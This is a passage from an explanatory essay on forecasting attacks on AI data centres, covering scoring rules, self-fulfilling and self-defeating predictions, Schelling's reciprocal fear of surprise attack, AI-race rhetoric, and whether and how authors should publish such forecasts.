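If a missed attack would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for issuing a warning is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. Two analysts who both put the probability of an attack at 10 per cent might therefore send their minister opposite reports, one with a warning and one without, if they weigh the two mistakes differently. The minister would think they disagreed about State A.

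Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Both analysts would then write "10 per cent", and the minister could apply the government's own view of false alarms.

This is also the reason not to exaggerate a number to be on the safe side. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an attack is 4 per cent but reports 20 because a missed attack would be terrible. The average Brier scores that the forecaster should expect are:

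Reporting 20 per cent: 0.04 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.96 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.064

Reporting 4 per cent: 0.04 × (0.04 − 1)² + 0.96 × (0.04 − 0)² ≈ 0.038

The exaggeration therefore makes the forecast worse, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs. It can also lead to bad decisions, because a minister who already intends to be cautious will add that caution to the forecaster's and count the same fear twice.

Rudner anticipated this sort of reply. He argued that someone who reports 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 per cent, and so had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. He is right about that, and a forecaster may reasonably spend longer on a question about war than on one about chip prices. But the decision to stop work doesn't have to push the number in a particular direction. A forecaster can also show how the answer depends on debatable choices, as with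 the base rates that ran from 7 to 93 per cent, so that readers don't have to share the forecaster's judgement about which choice is safest.

Values influence which questions people ask. Someone worried mainly about the balance of power may ask whether a state will attack a data centre to slow a rival's AI. Someone worried about civilians may ask how many people will lose access to payments or medical records when a data centre burns down. The answer to each question doesn't depend on who asked it, but a list of accurate answers can still mislead if every question is about how conflict could begin. Adding a few questions about peaceful outcomes, such as whether the United States and China will agree to inspect each other's largest data centres, gives readers a fairer picture.

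### Writing up a forecast

Here is an invented paragraph with most of these faults:

> Conflict over compute is inevitable. Experts put the risk of sabotage at 25 per cent, and this year's strikes on data centres show that it has already begun. State A will attack Northfield sooner or later, so State B has no choice but to strike first.

A writer could repair it in six steps.

1. Take out the advice. "No choice but to strike first" is a recommendation, and "inevitable" invites readers to give up on preventing the conflict. Both can wait until the forecast is finished.
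2. Turn what is left into a question that somebody could settle. "Sooner or later" becomes "between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031", and "attack" gets the definition used earlier.
3. Check that every number answers that question. Delaney's 25 per cent answers a different question. Even the illustrative 2 per cent for a documented attack covers every large AI data centre in the world, so the figure for Northfield alone must be lower. Suppose it is 0.3 per cent.
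4. Give the reasons, and state the confidence in a separate sentence. The strikes of 2026 belong here, along with the attackers' stated motives.
5. If you want to recommend something, say how much it would change the probability or the damage, what it would cost and what you value.
6. Show the forecast to someone who wants the opposite policy, and ask whether they would accept it as it stands.

The fifth step does the most damage to the original paragraph. Suppose that striking first would reduce the risk to Northfield from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent but create a 5 per cent chance of war. The strike would then make sense only if losing Northfield were more than 25 times as bad as the war (0.05 ÷ 0.002). Suppose also that State B could rent reserve capacity in another country for $3 million, and that this would reduce the loss from an attack from $2 billion to $500 million. The average saving would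 be 0.003 × $1.5 billion, or $4.5 million, which is more than the rent. The writer could now produce this:

> The probability that State A will attack Northfield between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, mainly to slow State B's AI development, is about 0.3 per cent. We have low confidence in this figure because we know of no earlier attack with that purpose. The 2026 strikes on data centres hardly change the figure, since the attackers gave other motives. Evidence that State A was rehearsing a raid would raise it. We recommend that State B rent reserve capacity abroad, which should save more than it costs. We recommend against striking first, because that would reduce a very small risk to one data centre but create a much larger risk of war, and we think a war would be far worse.

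A minister in State B who wanted to strike first could accept the first paragraph and disagree with the second. The minister could object to the first paragraph only by finding a fault in the evidence or the estimate.

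## When publishing a forecast changes the odds

Officials may act on a forecast about Northfield even if the author gives no advice. State B's officials might read it and add guards, making a raid less likely to succeed. State A's leaders might conclude that everyone already expects a raid and find it easier to order one.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its depositors. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit.

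In another of his examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both pile up weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people react to it. This is now usually called a self-defeating prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts social distancing or vaccination, which keeps infections down.

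Both effects make it harder to learn from a forecaster's record. Merton points out that someone who predicts a bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived without the rumour. A warning that prevents an attack, on the other hand, looks like a false alarm.

### A number that stays correct

Suppose, as an illustration, that publishing a higher probability of conflict makes conflict more likely according to this formula, with everything in per cent:

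Chance of conflict = 5 + (0.6 × published probability)

A forecaster who publishes 5 per cent raises the chance to 8, and one who publishes 8 raises it to 9.8. To find the number that comes true as stated, we set the published probability p equal to the chance that results:

p = 5 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 5 and p = 12.5

Now suppose, again as an illustration, that people respond to a warning by preventing conflict:

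Chance of conflict = 30 − (0.5 × published probability)

The only number that comes true as stated is then 20 per cent, because p = 30 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 30.

| Published probability | Chance afterwards if the forecast is self-fulfilling | Chance afterwards if it is self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 12.5% | **12.5%** | 23.75% |
| 20% | 17% | **20%** |
| 40% | 29% | 10% |

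A public forecast can therefore be correct even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, proved that such forecasts exist under certain conditions. For a single probability, the resulting chance can't be lower than a published forecast of 0 per cent or higher than one of 100 per cent. If the chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. Mathematicians call that number a fixed point.

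The chance may not change smoothly with the forecast, though. Suppose State B will buy new defences for Northfield only if the published probability of a successful attack is above 10 per cent, and that the chance of one is 15 per cent without the defences and 3 per cent with them. A forecast of 10 per cent or less leaves the chance at 15 per cent, and a higher forecast lowers it to 3 per cent, so every possible forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy there may be no correct public prediction, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

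*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random, if being right on average is enough. Suppose there are many sites like Northfield, and the forecaster publishes 10 per cent for seven out of every 12 and 10.1 per cent for the other five. Attackers then destroy 15 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, which is (7 × 15 + 5 × 3) ÷ 12 = 10 per cent overall, almost exactly as predicted. But the forecasts are nearly useless, because they hardly distinguish the sites at 15 per cent from those at 3. Perdomo warns that predictions can match outcomes in this way while explaining none of the variation between cases. His method also needs many outcomes to estimate how people react, and a five-year question about sabotage supplies only one.

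Scoring can reward forecasters for publishing the wrong number. An earlier calculation showed that exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, but it assumed that the forecast didn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. In the self-fulfilling example, publishing the correct 12.5 per cent gives an expected score of 0.109, while publishing 0 gives a better score of 0.05, even though the chance is then 5 per cent. In the self-defeating example, publishing 27.5 per cent gives the best expected score, although the chance is then about 16 per cent.

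Nobody knows the formula for how publishing a forecast of sabotage changes the probability of sabotage. To measure it, researchers would have to watch the same crisis unfold with and without the forecast. The response must depend on the audience, since a Manifold market with three traders is unlikely to influence a government, while a figure in a president's daily briefing might. The two sides may react in opposite ways. If State A's reaction adds 0.6 points to the probability for each point in the published forecast and State B's subtracts 0.5, the net effect is 0.1 points, so a modest error in either estimate could give it the wrong sign.

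### Each side's fear of the other's fear

When both governments read a forecast, each also knows what the other has read. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into an attack that neither wanted. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

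It seems as though a small suspicion should grow with each round of "he thinks I think". Schelling's model shows that, for calculating players, it doesn't. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Both sides know that the other has some probability, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether by mistake or irrationally. If the opponent otherwise intends to wait, a side's choices are worth:

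Waiting = (1 − P) × 1 − P × 0.5

Attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5

When P is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so neither side attacks deliberately. Each side can work out that the other will also choose to wait, so neither has any added reason to fear an attack. When P is 80 per cent, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting −0.2. Attacking becomes the better choice once P passes 50 per cent. If P is above 50 per cent for even one side, its opponent attacks first, and both end up attacking.

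In this model, a forecast that raised both sides' estimate of P from 5 to 15 per cent would have no effect on their decisions, but one that raised it from 45 to 55 per cent would start a war. The straight-line formula used earlier would not capture this difference.

Schelling does find ways for fear to build up gradually. People may shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation, and a divided committee may become more likely to vote for an attack as its members grow more afraid. A government with an unreliable warning system may tell its operators to respond to weaker evidence. The operators are then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to raise a false alarm, which gives the other side more to fear.

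Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent, since 4 = 2 + (0.5 × 4). If an alarming forecast raises the 2 per cent to 3 per cent, both chances settle at 6 per cent. The forecast directly adds one percentage point, and the two sides' reactions to each other add another.

This mechanism is probably weaker for data centres than for missiles. Hitting an enemy's missiles first can stop the enemy from firing them, but wrecking Northfield wouldn't usually stop State B from attacking State A's data centres, because the drones or hackers would be somewhere else. If State A expects sabotage, it therefore has good reason to guard its sites and keep backups, but little reason to strike first. In the bargaining model, State A is tempted to attack when it believes it will soon be much weaker. A forecast that State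 B is about to win an AI race may therefore be more provocative than a forecast of sabotage.

### What talk of a race has done

Americans have wrongly believed before that they were losing a race. In the late 1950s, many politicians and journalists thought the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to help cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still continued a build-up that led to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

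The missile gap resembles Merton's pattern, because a false belief in a Soviet lead came before a real one. But the Soviet government had other reasons to build missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries never fought the war that people feared. The episode is better evidence that alarming estimates can affect budgets than that they cause attacks.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They gave reasons to expect these effects but didn't measure them. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

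Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea spread. American fears grew in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls in 2022. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Schmidt and Wang later joined Hendrycks in writing the paper that introduced MAIM.

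The article argues that this story misrepresents China. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. If the article is right, American policymakers may be preparing for a race to AGI that China hasn't joined, and their preparations could lead China to join it.

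There is some evidence that American talk of an AI race has affected debate in China. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the new American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's remark, reported by an American researcher who was there, but such a reaction would make race talk self-fulfilling.

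Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes another effect. Companies and governments use the race to argue against safety rules, saying that any delay would help a rival. He thinks this is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security, because rivals catch up so quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

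These accounts make it plausible that race talk affects policy, but they don't show how policy would have developed without it. China had announced ambitious goals, and American officials might have restricted chip exports anyway. The effect also hasn't always been in the same direction. The Biden administration used the race to justify keeping chips from China, while Trump's advisers have used it to justify selling American hardware as widely as possible.

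The sources also overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the forthcoming research on which much of Transformer's 2026 article is based. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the organisations that, according to the article, influenced Biden's policy. This doesn't make the history wrong, but a forecaster shouldn't count the paper and the article as independent findings. Neither describes a case in which a published forecast led one state to attack another's data centre.

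### Whether silence would be safer

There is good reason to think publication matters little. Hendrycks and Khoja told critics who doubted governments' foresight that cyber commands need little prompting to prepare attacks on AI data centres. If the plans already exist, an essay can't cause officials to write them.

However, a leader has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out, and public discussion could make a raid seem more acceptable to leaders and voters who know nothing about the plans. The response to the CNAS report showed that an author can't count on readers to distinguish describing a strike from proposing one.

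Withholding a forecast can also make conflict more likely. In the self-defeating example, publishing the correct 20 per cent lowers the chance of conflict by ten points compared with publishing zero. Suppose an author can't tell which of the two formulas applies, and that silence has the same effect as publishing zero. Publishing a probability p then lowers the chance of conflict by 0.5p under the self-defeating formula and raises it by 0.6p under the other. On average, publishing lowers the chance of conflict only if the author is at least 55 per cent confident that people will respond by preventing it.

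That calculation leaves out the damage an attack would do. A warning can reduce the damage even if it doesn't change the probability of an attack, because people can prepare, as MiroHost did in Kyiv by reserving capacity abroad. If careful forecasters stay silent, the public is also left with claims from people who have something to sell or a policy to promote.

### Choices open to an author

An author who expects a strong reaction can make the forecast conditional. No single number was correct when State B's purchase of defences depended on the forecast, but the author could write "15 per cent if State B doesn't buy the defences, and 3 per cent if it does." Both numbers remain correct whatever State B decides. Boeken and colleagues compare conditional forecasts with climate scientists' projections of temperature under different levels of air pollution.

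The method works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. If State A reads the forecast and attacks before the defences are ready, the 3 per cent will be too low. The forecaster would then also need to specify what State A does.

Only one of the conditions will come about, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.03 if State B buys the defences and 0.13 if it doesn't, because a 3 per cent risk leaves less uncertainty than a 15 per cent one. A forecaster who cares about scores therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger of having no defences, so that State B buys them, and nobody would find out. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this, so readers also need to see the reasons for each number.

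When a forecast depends on a state's choice between two options, authors should usually publish the odds for both. "If State B expands Northfield in secret, the chance of a raid is 9 per cent" may sound like a threat when it appears alone. Adding "and if it admits inspectors, the chance is 2 per cent" shows State B that it has an alternative. Journalists may still quote only the frightening half, but putting both figures in one sentence makes that harder. Authors should be more careful about combining the figures into an overall chance. If secrecy has a 30 per cent chance, the overall chance of a raid is (0.3 × 9) + (0.7 × 2) = 4.1 per cent, but publishing that figure may change State B's decision about secrecy, and therefore the odds.

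A forecast that states what would lower the risk gives a frightened government an alternative to attacking. Schelling imagines two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business without it. In the false-alarm example, better warning systems on both sides might cut the basic chance of a mistaken attack from 2 per cent to 1, which would reduce each side's total from 4 per cent to 2. A forecaster can report that State A would then benefit from helping State B improve its system, without recommending that it do so.

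A remedy that changes people's incentives is likely to work better than reassurance. Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to break a vicious circle. The United States introduced deposit insurance in 1933, which gave people a reason to leave their money in a bank even if they believed a rumour about it. But publishing a detailed remedy can also reveal a site's weaknesses to an attacker, so forecasters may have to keep the public version vague.

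Private circulation avoids that problem. It makes the most sense when a forecast depends on a particular weakness at a named site, or when an attack may be only days away, because the owner can act without alarming everyone else. But outsiders can't correct a forecast they never see. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Experts on China could have challenged the claim much sooner if he had made it in public.

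An author who circulates a forecast privately can leave a dated, sealed copy with a trusted third party, who opens it after the deadline. Others can then score the forecast, but this doesn't help them find a mistake while officials are still relying on it. The sabotage question covers five years and names no site, so an author has little reason to keep an answer private. A public forecast with both branches would give State B time to choose the safer one.
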